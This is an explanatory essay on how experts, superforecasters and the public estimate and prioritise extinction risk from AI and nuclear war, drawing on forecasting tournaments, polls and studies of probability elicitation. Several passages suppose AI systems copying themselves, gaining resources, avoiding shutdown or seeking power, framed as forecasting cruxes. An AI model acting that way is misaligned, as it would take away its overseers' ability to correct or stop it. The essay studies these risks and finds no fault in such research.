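Participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, and the researchers turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all with answers due by 2030. For each question, participants estimated the chance of a "yes" and what their AI forecast would then be. A good crux has to be reasonably likely to change someone's forecast, so an alarming event that almost nobody expects scores poorly. The table gives median answers for four questions.

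| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of it | Sceptics: AI forecast if it happens | Concerned: chance of it | Concerned: AI forecast if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The median superforecaster gives AI extinction at least 5% | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
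| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% |

The most informative question for each group was whether people like them would change their minds. Apart from that, the sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and about AI systems caught seeking power, while the concerned group cared most about research on keeping AI under control. The median participant in each group said that a law requiring tests of AI systems before release would not change their forecast.

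The concerned group thought a war between major powers would raise AI risk to 40%. Such a war would also make nuclear catastrophe more likely, so it might raise both risks without changing which one people rank higher.

The best question for reducing disagreement between the two sides was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would be expected to narrow a gap of almost 23 percentage points by 5.35%, or about one point.

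That pair's forecasts show why the figure is so low. The sceptic gave AI a 0.2% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the concerned participant gave it 22.9%. If METR found the dangerous abilities, the sceptic would hardly move and the concerned participant would rise to 30.5%, so they would disagree more. If METR found nothing by the end of 2030, the concerned participant would fall to 19.4%. Both thought this second outcome much more likely, so the researchers expected the gap to shrink slightly.

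Even real disasters might not make the groups agree. The median sceptic's forecast would rise to only 1.3% if AI systems killed large numbers of people twice, with more deaths the second time.

### Why informed people stayed apart

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* recounts a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann that would rule out this kind of disagreement between perfectly rational people who begin with the same probabilities. If each knows the other's current estimate and knows that the other is rational, their estimates must match. In practice, the assumption most likely to fail is that they begin with the same probabilities.

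How much new evidence changes an estimate depends on the starting point. Suppose a sceptic gives AI a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a concerned person gives it 25%. Both then learn something that is five times as likely to be true in a world heading for that catastrophe as in one that isn't. Under the standard rule for updating probabilities, both should multiply their odds by five, which raises the sceptic's estimate to 0.5% and the concerned person's to 62.5%. Both have reasoned correctly, but the gap between them has grown from about 25 percentage points to 62. Enough strong evidence would bring their estimates together, but evidence about the year 2100 arrives slowly.

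According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems.

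Timing accounts for part of the disagreement. Both the concerned group and the sceptics gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at almost all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that, within the next thousand years, AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable, and the concerned group gave 40%. A sceptic who ranks AI low for this century might therefore rank it much higher over a longer period.

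Karger and colleagues give a less flattering explanation for the stalemate in the tournament, suggesting that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when they can't be proved wrong in their lifetime. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried others were about the long run. The difference between their short-term and long-term forecasts is weak evidence of bias, since anyone who expects AI to become dangerous only after some decades would make the same forecasts. Their overestimate of others' worry is harder to explain away, because the researchers could check it against those people's answers.

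The choice of participants also made agreement less likely. The researchers running the second study chose its 22 participants because they disagreed strongly with each other, and a group that small can't represent everyone with an informed opinion. Scholars who do joint research with their opponents seem to change their minds more often, but they can run an experiment and look at the result. In a survey of such scholars described in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated.

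Without a result to look at, people have to decide whose judgement to trust. The median sceptic would not change their view at all if leading AI safety researchers became much less worried. One explained that a change in the researchers' views was no reason to change their own, because the researchers "seem to think very differently to me". Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would follow their peers mainly because they would take a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of important new information, but the study could not rule out that participants would simply want to agree with their peers.

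## Why is a risk that people call likely not a top priority?

People can call a catastrophe likely and still want the government to deal with other problems first. Americans treated nuclear war this way during the Cold War, and many treat AI this way now. This is partly because people asked to name the top issues have to choose among them, whereas they can call any number of risks likely. People also seem to care about who would suffer and whose job it is to protect them, as well as how many would die. Psychologists disagree about how much of the remaining gap between perceived likelihood and priority is error.

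### The same gap for both risks

Jain polled 3,008 registered US voters for The Argument, an online magazine, between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Extinction from AI seemed likely to 27% of them, and 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, so only about 2% did both. People who expected extinction were hardly more likely than other voters to put AI in their top two (about 7% compared with about 5%).

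Jain's article doesn't quote the extinction question or mention a time frame. A voter who thought extinction was likely at some point in the next thousand years could sensibly rank AI below the cost of living.

Jain argues that AI's dangers stay theoretical for voters until they see the effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then change quickly. As evidence, he notes that voters oppose banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where AI has already had the most effect. AI's importance to voters seems to be growing. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find* reports that AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in a 2026 poll, but had risen more than any other.

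No poll seems to have asked the same two questions about nuclear war. The closest is a YouGov (2025) poll in which 46% of Americans thought their country was likely to get into a nuclear war within ten years. 65% were concerned about experiencing one themselves, but 52% had not considered what they would do in an attack. The 46% isn't comparable with Jain's 27%, because a nuclear war would not necessarily end humanity.

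Other surveys suggest that nuclear war is rarely on people's minds. Lytle and Karl surveyed more than 1,500 Americans for *Understanding Americans’ Perceptions of Nuclear Weapons Risk and Subsequent Behavior* and found that most don't think about the possibility of a nuclear attack. CISAC's *Making the threat of nuclear war personal* describes a 2020 survey in which millennials chose the most important issues facing the world. Corruption and unemployment were the only issues that a majority chose, and nuclear war was far down the list.

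The gap between perceived risk and priority was just as wide during the Cold War. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies. In one, people in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three on average. About 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving one as poor. Fiske wrote that people were in effect giving themselves about one chance in three of dying in a nuclear attack. Yet most seldom worried about it and did nothing beyond telling pollsters that they supported a freeze on nuclear weapons.

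Antinuclear activists held much the same opinions about nuclear war as everyone else, only somewhat more strongly. They differed mainly in how often they thought about it and in believing that citizens could help prevent it. People can therefore give a risk low priority because they feel helpless, as well as because they are indifferent.

### Do priorities express values or mistakes?

In *Priorities for Preventive Action*, Friedman tested whether Americans set priorities badly because they misjudge how much harm different risks cause. He asked 3,000 people about 100 life-threatening risks, including cancer, bicycle accidents, nuclear war and AI. Each person made 60 comparisons between two risks, 15 on each of four qualities picked at random from nine. Because they had to choose one risk each time, people couldn't call everything a top priority. A risk's score on a quality was the share of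 its comparisons on that quality in which people chose it.

Respondents knew roughly which risks kill the most people. Their scores for deaths in the past year had a correlation of 0.82 with the real figures. But the harm they thought a risk caused only weakly predicted how much they wanted the federal government to spend on it. Other things being equal, a risk that won ten percentage points more of its harm comparisons won only about one point more of its spending comparisons. The same ten-point increase went with about four points more on spending when the comparisons were about unfairness to victims, and about three when they were about the government's responsibility to reduce the risk.

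Harm alone explained a third of the variation in spending priorities, and adding unfairness and responsibility raised this to 83%. For example, respondents ranked terrorism only 51st for deaths but second for both unfairness and government responsibility, and third for spending. The same pattern appeared among Republicans, Democrats and the other groups Friedman examined.

Friedman concludes that voters' priorities mostly reflect their values. Motorcyclists choose to take a risk and victims of terrorism don't, so a voter may want more spent on preventing terrorism while knowing that motorcycles kill more people. If Friedman is right, telling voters how dangerous something is won't change their priorities much.

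His results for nuclear war and AI seem to support this conclusion, but they also show its main weakness.

| Rank among 100 risks (1 is highest) | Nuclear war | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to Americans last year | 96 | 95 |
| Possible harm in a disastrous year | 5 | 97 |
| Unfairness to victims | 11 | 93 |
| Government's responsibility | 1 | 69 |
| Worry | 7 | 90 |
| Priority for spending | 21 | 88 |

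Respondents correctly saw that neither risk had done much harm the year before, but they ranked nuclear war 67 places above AI for spending. Nuclear war won 66% of its spending comparisons and AI won 26%. Differences in unfairness and responsibility, each multiplied by the strength of its effect in Friedman's model, account for about 34 points of that 40-point gap.

However, respondents also ranked AI 97th for the harm it could do in a disastrous year, sixteen places below arthritis. Most AI safety researchers would call this a factual mistake. Beliefs about the harm a risk could do in such a year had no clear effect on priorities in Friedman's main analysis, but they did have one in a second analysis that allowed for differences between respondents. Friedman also carried out the survey several years before ChatGPT, when few people had reason to think about AI as a threat to life.

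The accuracy of people's beliefs about deaths also gives less reason to trust their beliefs about risks like these. People can learn that cancer kills more Americans than tornadoes do by noticing what happens to those around them, but nobody can learn the chance of human extinction that way. People may also call nuclear war the government's responsibility because they already want money spent on preventing it. Friedman accepts that voters could be using such judgements to justify policies they support for other reasons.

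### Insensitivity to scale

The opposing view is that people neglect huge disasters because their feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of victims. *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1997) describes experiments in which people thought that saving a fixed number of lives did more good when fewer people were at risk. For example, saving 1,000 people out of 10,000 would seem better than saving 1,000 out of a million. This preference is harder to defend as a matter of values than a preference for protecting victims of terrorism, because both options save the same number of people.

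Slovic (2007) argues in *If I look at the mass I will never act* that numbness to large death tolls helps explain why people who would go to great lengths to rescue one person have repeatedly ignored genocide. If eight billion deaths feel little worse than one billion, both nuclear war and AI will get less attention than their possible death tolls would justify. AI would probably lose more attention, because much of the case for putting it first is that an AI catastrophe is more likely than a nuclear war to kill everyone.

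Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, tested whether prompting people to think harder about scale would change their priorities. In a survey of 185 Americans, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction this century was 5%, but the median respondent said the chance would have to be 30% for preventing extinction to become society's highest priority. Among 143 people in China, the figures were 15% and 40%.

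The researchers then asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be to deserve top priority. Half of them first answered the same question about a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of a million people. Thinking about the city lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. But it had no clear effect on how respondents would divide resources between preventing extinction and other goals, such as healthcare and education.

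In another experiment, some participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply an event's probability by the harm it would do. The training didn't change their priorities either, but it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%.

These results are evidence against the idea that people would make preventing extinction their top priority if someone explained its scale to them, though a short exercise may be too weak to change a settled opinion. The results fit Friedman's view better. Coleman and colleagues suggest that people may care more about relieving suffering now than about protecting humanity's future, but they didn't study this closely. They also asked about extinction in general, so their results can't show whether people would treat AI and nuclear war differently.

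The answers also depended heavily on whether people had to weigh extinction against other issues. When the researchers asked about extinction alone, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". When another group ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Agreement that AI risk should be "a global priority" may be just as weak a guide to what people would give up to reduce it.

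### Is extinction worse than near-extinction?

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) turned Parfit's comparison of two catastrophic wars into an experiment. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and 100% dying. The researchers counted people who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

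Other participants answered altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile without killing them. A third included a reminder that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and have a long future. In the last, the survivors' descendants would live for a very long time in a world without war, crime or sadness.

| Share who found extinction uniquely bad | British public | US public |
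|---|---|---|
| Original version | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% |
| Perfect future | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people concentrate on the immediate victims and neglect the long term. The reminder roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad, so some people seem to have overlooked the future. But half of the British participants and most of the Americans still disagreed after reading it. They may think the deaths of living people matter more than the loss of future generations, which is a moral position and not an oversight. The last version also makes extinction look worse than most people would expect. In a separate US survey by the same researchers, participants thought the future would be only about as good as the present.

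The researchers also gave the original version to people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, recruited through an effective altruism newsletter and related social media groups. Of the 28 who ranked the outcomes as expected, 24 found extinction uniquely bad. The sample is tiny, and many of them had probably read Parfit's argument. Still, the contrast with the public is large, and it helps explain how two people who assign the same probabilities to the risks could rank them differently. Someone who thinks nuclear war would leave survivors but AI might not has a much stronger reason to put AI first if they also find extinction uniquely bad.

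### What makes people want to act?

Extinction also seems to be a poor subject for a campaign. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages and picked the ones that would do the most and the least to make them act, for instance by signing a petition.

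Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Those about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. They came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues want the public to demand AI regulation, and they accept that AI could cause extinction, so they had no obvious reason to make the extinction theme look weak. But they had already argued from earlier research that jobs and children were the best themes, and they wrote the messages themselves. People who expect a theme to succeed may unintentionally write better messages for it. The researchers tried to limit such differences by keeping the messages similar in length.

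Three messages are also too few to represent a theme. One unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, lowered the average for mental health. Respondents compared messages only with each other, so the results don't show that warnings about extinction have no effect. The results measure what people say would make them act, not whether they act or how likely they think a danger is.

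The researchers explain the result partly by people's lack of personal experience of an AI catastrophe. They think nuclear war was different in 1983, when the television film *The Day After* showed Americans the aftermath of a nuclear attack, because many people remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. They cite the film as a success in changing opinion and policy, but Fiske's review found a weaker effect. The film and its publicity made people think about nuclear war more, but this faded after several weeks. Study after study found no change in viewers' policy preferences, and the White House and Congress received no flood of letters. Nuclear war did not become a lasting priority even though the danger was familiar and a huge audience had seen it shown vividly.

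### Support for government plans

People are much more willing to support precautions when they don't have to choose between them. In January 2022, YouGov asked Britons what was likely to cause human extinction and which threats the government should have contingency plans for.

| Threat | Among the most likely causes of extinction | Government should plan for it |
|---|---|---|
| A pandemic | 30% | 84% |
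| Climate change | 42% | 81% |
| Nuclear war | 43% | 79% |
| Bees dying out | 16% | 72% |
| Robots or AI | 7% | 43% |

Here, far more people wanted a plan for each threat than named it as a likely cause, which reverses the gap between likelihood and priority in Jain's poll. Nuclear war led AI by about six to one on the list of causes, but by less than two to one on planning.

Plans for AI still had unusually little support and fell short of a majority, while 57% wanted plans for asteroid strikes. Some people may have thought the danger from AI too remote, or been unable to imagine what a plan would contain. Others may not have seen it as the government's job, which would fit Friedman's survey, where Americans ranked AI low for government responsibility. That view may have changed since, at least in the United States, where Quinnipiac's 2026 poll found overwhelming support for guardrails.

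## How far can the probability estimates be trusted?

Nobody can check whether the AI experts' 3% estimate for extinction from AI is well calibrated, or the nuclear experts' 0.55% estimate for extinction from nuclear weapons. The available tests mostly measure short-run accuracy, and so far neither experts nor superforecasters have done better on them. Changing a question's format can also shift the public's answers by a factor of hundreds of thousands. The order of the two risks is probably more reliable than the size of either, but for catastrophe rather than extinction, even the order can depend on the method used to combine the forecasts.

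### What survival would show

If AI has not wiped out humanity by 2100, the superforecasters, who gave that outcome a 0.38% chance, will look slightly more accurate than the AI experts, who gave it 3%. The difference will be slight because both groups thought it very likely that AI would not cause extinction, at 99.62% and 97%. Someone who began undecided between the two estimates should end up only about 51% confident in the superforecasters'.

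Telling 0.38% from 3% would take many more trials. In a hundred independent worlds like ours, there would be a 68% chance of no AI extinctions if the lower figure were right, and a 5% chance if the higher one were. Researchers can similarly test whether a forecaster's 1% estimates are generally accurate by collecting hundreds of unrelated events to which the forecaster gives about that chance and counting how many occur. But someone who is good at judging rare storms or bankruptcies might still be bad at judging AI.

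Scoring extinction forecasts would also be one-sided. People can calculate scores only if extinction hasn't happened, so a forecaster who says it is impossible will always have the best score. Survivors could score forecasts of a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, though it would still be a single event.

The published intervals around these estimates don't measure this uncertainty. For extinction from any cause, the upper end of the superforecasters' 95% confidence interval was only about twice the lower end. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that such an interval describes the group's median answer and leaves out each forecaster's own uncertainty. Recruiting more superforecasters would narrow the interval even if none of them knew any more about 2100.

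### What the estimates rest on

A forecaster estimating the risk of nuclear catastrophe can start with about eighty years of history and a disputed list of near misses. The forecaster can then use models of fires, soot and harvests to estimate how many people a given war would kill, though the modelling teams disagree. There is no precedent for judging whether billions of deaths would lead to extinction.

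Forecasters have plenty of data on how fast AI systems are improving and how much companies spend on them, but these trends only help predict what AI will be able to do. The risk also depends on whether future systems would seek control, whether people could stop them and whether everyone would die as a result. On those questions, forecasters rely mostly on arguments and on tests of less capable systems. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which uses estimates of AI risk in a model of economic growth, describes its own figures as "rough numerical guesses vaguely linked to the experts' narratives".

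Small disagreements about each step can produce a large disagreement about the overall probability. Suppose an AI extinction requires four things to go wrong. Someone who gives each a 20% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, gets 0.16% overall. Someone who gives each 40% gets 2.56%, sixteen times as high. Three twofold differences could produce an eightfold gap, about the size of the one between superforecasters and AI experts on AI extinction, without either group being wildly wrong about any one step.

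The groups disagreed least about nuclear catastrophe, the outcome with the most history to draw on. Closer agreement doesn't make their estimates accurate, since both groups could be misreading the same short history. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* (XPT is the tournament's abbreviation) points out that major disagreements remain after almost 80 years of experience with nuclear weapons.

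The experts' figures also depend on who stayed in the tournament. According to another reader of the announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The reader suspected that those who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that humanity might not survive the century. This is a guess, since nobody measured the participants' personalities, but the high dropout rate makes it possible.

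### How the question shapes small numbers

People asked for a probability tend to choose round numbers, and most round percentages are too large for these risks. On a scale of whole percentages, the lowest answer above zero is 1%, which is more than thirteen times the superforecasters' median for nuclear extinction. Someone who thinks the chance is one in 100,000 would have to answer either 0% or 1%, which is a thousand times higher than what they believe.

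The most common answer may also be far from the median. In the Rethink Priorities survey on extinction from AI by 2100, Americans' most common answer was about 1%, but their median answer was about 15%. A journalist could report either that the typical American thinks extinction from AI is very unlikely or that half of Americans give it a chance of about 15% or more. The people who answered 1% probably include some who meant "almost certainly not" and some who had a specific number in mind.

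The tournament's organisers found a much larger effect when they changed the format. They asked 912 college graduates for percentages, and the median answers were 5% for extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction from AI. In a follow-up survey, they gave people from the same sample ten examples of known probabilities, such as a one-in-two chance that a coin lands on tails and a one-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The medians fell to one in 15 million for extinction from any cause and one in 30 million for extinction from AI.

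Both answers fell by a factor of more than half a million, which no new fact about the world can explain. The examples probably served as anchors, numbers that pull later answers towards them. One example, the one-in-10-million chance that a random newborn becomes US president, is close to the median answers. Percentages may be anchors too, because people mostly see them used for events with a reasonable chance of happening, such as rain or an election win.

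Yet AI's share of the total risk changed little, from 40% in the first format to 50% in the second. People seem to have had a rough idea of how the risks compared but little idea of their absolute size. If their estimates for nuclear war would have fallen by a similar factor, AI and nuclear war would have stayed in the same order despite the change of format.

An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the format had probably affected the tournament's participants less, because the experts mostly had settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A reader replied that the effect could still be large. If the format inflated the experts' answers by even a factor of a thousand, correcting for it would lower their 3% for AI extinction to about one in 33,000. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said that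 researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, so the tournament's figures could be too high or too low.

Naming a cause can also distort answers. In a 2023 YouGov poll, more Americans were concerned about AI ending humanity than about humanity ending at all. Their answers about likelihood were also hard to reconcile, since 70% thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 51% thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within the next thousand years. The nuclear question had no deadline, but few people were probably thinking of a war more than a thousand years away. Adding up separate estimates for each cause can therefore give a total well above the one the same people would give if asked for it directly.

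### Do better formats help?

Showing people the odds of familiar events only partly solves the problem. *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015) describes three experiments in which people estimated the chances of unlikely hazards on either a "1 in x" or an "x in 100,000" scale. Some also saw a set of comparison risks or a risk ladder, which lists known risks in order of probability. The comparisons reduced the most extreme overestimates of rare events. But the choice of scale still strongly affected answers, and answers on different scales agreed no better than without the comparisons. The new scale and the examples may therefore both have lowered the estimates in the organisers' follow-up survey.

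According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally see a risk as greater when they read it as a frequency, such as "5 in 100", than as a percentage. But in *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study of avalanche forecasts in Scotland, people asked to estimate a risk sometimes gave lower numbers as frequencies than as percentages. These findings are consistent, because if "5 in 100" feels more dangerous than "5%", a person needs a smaller number to express the same worry.

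In the "1 in X" format, a larger X means a smaller risk, but some readers take one in 700 to be more likely than one in 500. A respondent who made the same mistake might write a huge number to express great alarm. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* recommends giving the same figure in several formats, and describes frequencies as more useful than percentages below 1%, where percentages need decimals. But numbers this small are difficult even as frequencies. In *What Very Small Numbers Mean*, Cohen, Ferrell and Johnson report five experiments in which people converted proportions below 1% between frequencies, decimals and displays of dots. The participants made systematic errors in perceiving the quantities, in responding and in converting one kind of number into another.

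Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, explains that people usually treat tiny probabilities as zero but give them too much weight once someone asks about them, so asking can change the belief a researcher wants to measure. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to try comparative questions, such as whether a risk is higher or lower than that of being struck by lightning. It also planned to test skilled forecasters in simulated worlds where researchers know the true probabilities. Success in these simulations would show that a forecaster can tell one in 100,000 from one in 100 million when the rules are known, which is easier than doing so for AI.

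### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The biggest surprises were about AI. The table shows the probabilities each group had given to the actual results on three tests of AI systems and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

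| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score achieved on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with the same result. Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023, and both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress. By the second year the machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, while the superforecasters' were still too low.

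Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both areas, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Their better AI forecasts could therefore reflect a general expectation of rapid change in their own fields as much as insight into AI.

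Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical forecaster did no better than two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The rules had an advantage because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical forecaster and may have beaten the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

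The nuclear forecasts have had a much weaker test. Participants estimated the chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2024 and by 2030. None did by 2024, and the 2030 question is still open. The 2024 result is little help in telling whether 0.5% or 2% was the better estimate, because both implied that such an attack was very unlikely. Similarly, security specialists in 2005 gave a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. None came, but there was an 80% chance of that even if their estimate was right. Forecasters have learned that they underestimated the speed of AI progress, but they have learned very little about whether their nuclear estimates were too high or too low.

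### From test scores to the year 2100

The AI results are a reason to think that the superforecasters' 2022 estimates of AI risk were too low, because dangerous systems may arrive sooner than they expected. But most of the disagreement between superforecasters and AI experts was about what advanced AI would do, and a mathematics score doesn't show whether a system would resist control. Someone could correct the superforecasters' error about the speed of AI progress, keep the rest of their reasoning, and still estimate a risk well below 3%.

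The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on short-run questions and their estimates of risk by 2100. Knowing who was right about 2024 therefore doesn't show whose forecast for 2100 to trust. One reason may be that people with opposite views of AI risk often gave similar answers to the short-run questions. Morris acknowledges that if the most and least worried forecasters expect the same events by 2030, those events can't show who is right about 2100.

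Some of the 2030 questions should be more informative. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists.

In the longest-running test, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored predictions made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years (*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*). Specialists were better than generalists at predicting nuclear proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries. This is some reason to trust nuclear specialists' forecasts over decades. But proliferation is slow and has happened several times, while nobody has any practice at predicting nuclear wars between great powers. *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), which defends superforecasting against critics who think it neglects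 extreme events, concedes that it is unclear how much the methods can improve judgements of rare, high-impact events.

### Is predicting other forecasters a good test?

Reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting each other's answers, can produce results within days instead of decades. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call this a "silver standard"; the gold standard is accuracy about real outcomes. The rules have to prevent forecasters from colluding or settling on an easy guess, so that the best strategy is to work out what a thoughtful forecaster would conclude.

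On short-run questions, accuracy in predicting other people's views is closely correlated with accuracy in predicting events. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the tournament participants who best predicted others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. If their skill extends to the long run, the true risks are probably lower than the medians suggest.

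But the same pattern could appear without any skill. People often assume that others think as they do. Suppose the median forecast is 1%. Someone who believes 1% will guess that others say about 1%, while someone who believes 20% might guess 5%. The first person scores better just for holding a common opinion. The tournament offers some support for this explanation, since Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated others' worry. A lone forecaster who had noticed a real danger would fail the test just as one who was wrong would. And because good predictors gave lower figures for every risk, the result bears more on the size of the risks than on their order.

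### Combining the estimates

A single probability depends on how differing forecasts are combined, even when they all come from one group. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 1,321 answered the main question about extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. Kestin and Soares note that the median answer was 5% but the mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures.

The simplest way to combine two groups' medians is to take their arithmetic mean. For AI extinction, the mean of 0.38% and 3% is 1.69%. The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds, where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds here are 0.003815 and 0.030928. The square root of their product is 0.010862, which converts back to a probability of about 1.07%.

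The table applies both methods to the tournament's medians for 2100, with equal weight for superforecasters and for experts in the risk concerned.

| Outcome by 2100 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe | 6.0% | 5.7% |
| AI catastrophe | 7.1% | 5.2% |
| Nuclear extinction | 0.31% | 0.20% |
| AI extinction | 1.69% | 1.07% |

AI is about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, whether the estimates are combined with the arithmetic or the geometric mean. For catastrophe, AI ranks first under the arithmetic mean, but nuclear war ranks first under the geometric mean. That ranking also depends on how much weight the experts get. AI ranks first once they get about a third of the weight under the arithmetic mean, or about 60% under the geometric mean.

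*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for combining forecasts with the arithmetic mean. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25%. The arithmetic mean gives each event one in three. The geometric mean of odds gives each 32.5%, so the total is only 97.5% when it should be 100%. The arithmetic mean also suits cases where one expert is right but nobody knows which, and calculations of expected loss, which depend directly on probabilities. The geometric mean gives enormous influence to wildly overconfident forecasters. Some tournament participants, mostly superforecasters, gave extinction a probability of exactly zero, and one such answer would make a whole group's geometric mean zero. The analysis in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* had to leave those answers out.

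The case for the geometric mean is that the arithmetic mean almost ignores very low forecasts. If the superforecasters cut their estimate of AI extinction a hundredfold, to 0.0038%, the arithmetic mean would fall only from 1.69% to 1.50%, but the geometric mean would fall tenfold, to 0.11%. The larger fall is better if the superforecasters had a good reason for the change. The geometric mean also gives the same result whether people combine their estimates before or after updating on evidence whose strength they agree on, but the arithmetic mean generally doesn't. *Support for Geometric Pooling* discusses a related mathematical result, that an arithmetic mean giving weight to everyone can't, except in trivial cases, match what a person would conclude by treating the others' opinions as evidence.

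Replies to *Average probabilities, not log odds* point out that medians and geometric means of odds have consistently beaten arithmetic means on Metaculus's yes-or-no questions. But those are questions whose answers we now know, and none of them can have been about human extinction.

Which method is better depends on why the forecasters disagree. In one reply's example, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth puts it at one in ten. The arithmetic mean is about one in 100, which is absurd. In another reply's example, the question is about a virus and only the tenth person has looked up the answer, so the high figure deserves most of the weight. Superforecasters and AI experts disagree mainly about which assumptions to start from, and neither group has looked up the answer. Their disagreement is closer to having two rival models and not knowing which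 is right, so the arithmetic mean seems slightly better for AI extinction.

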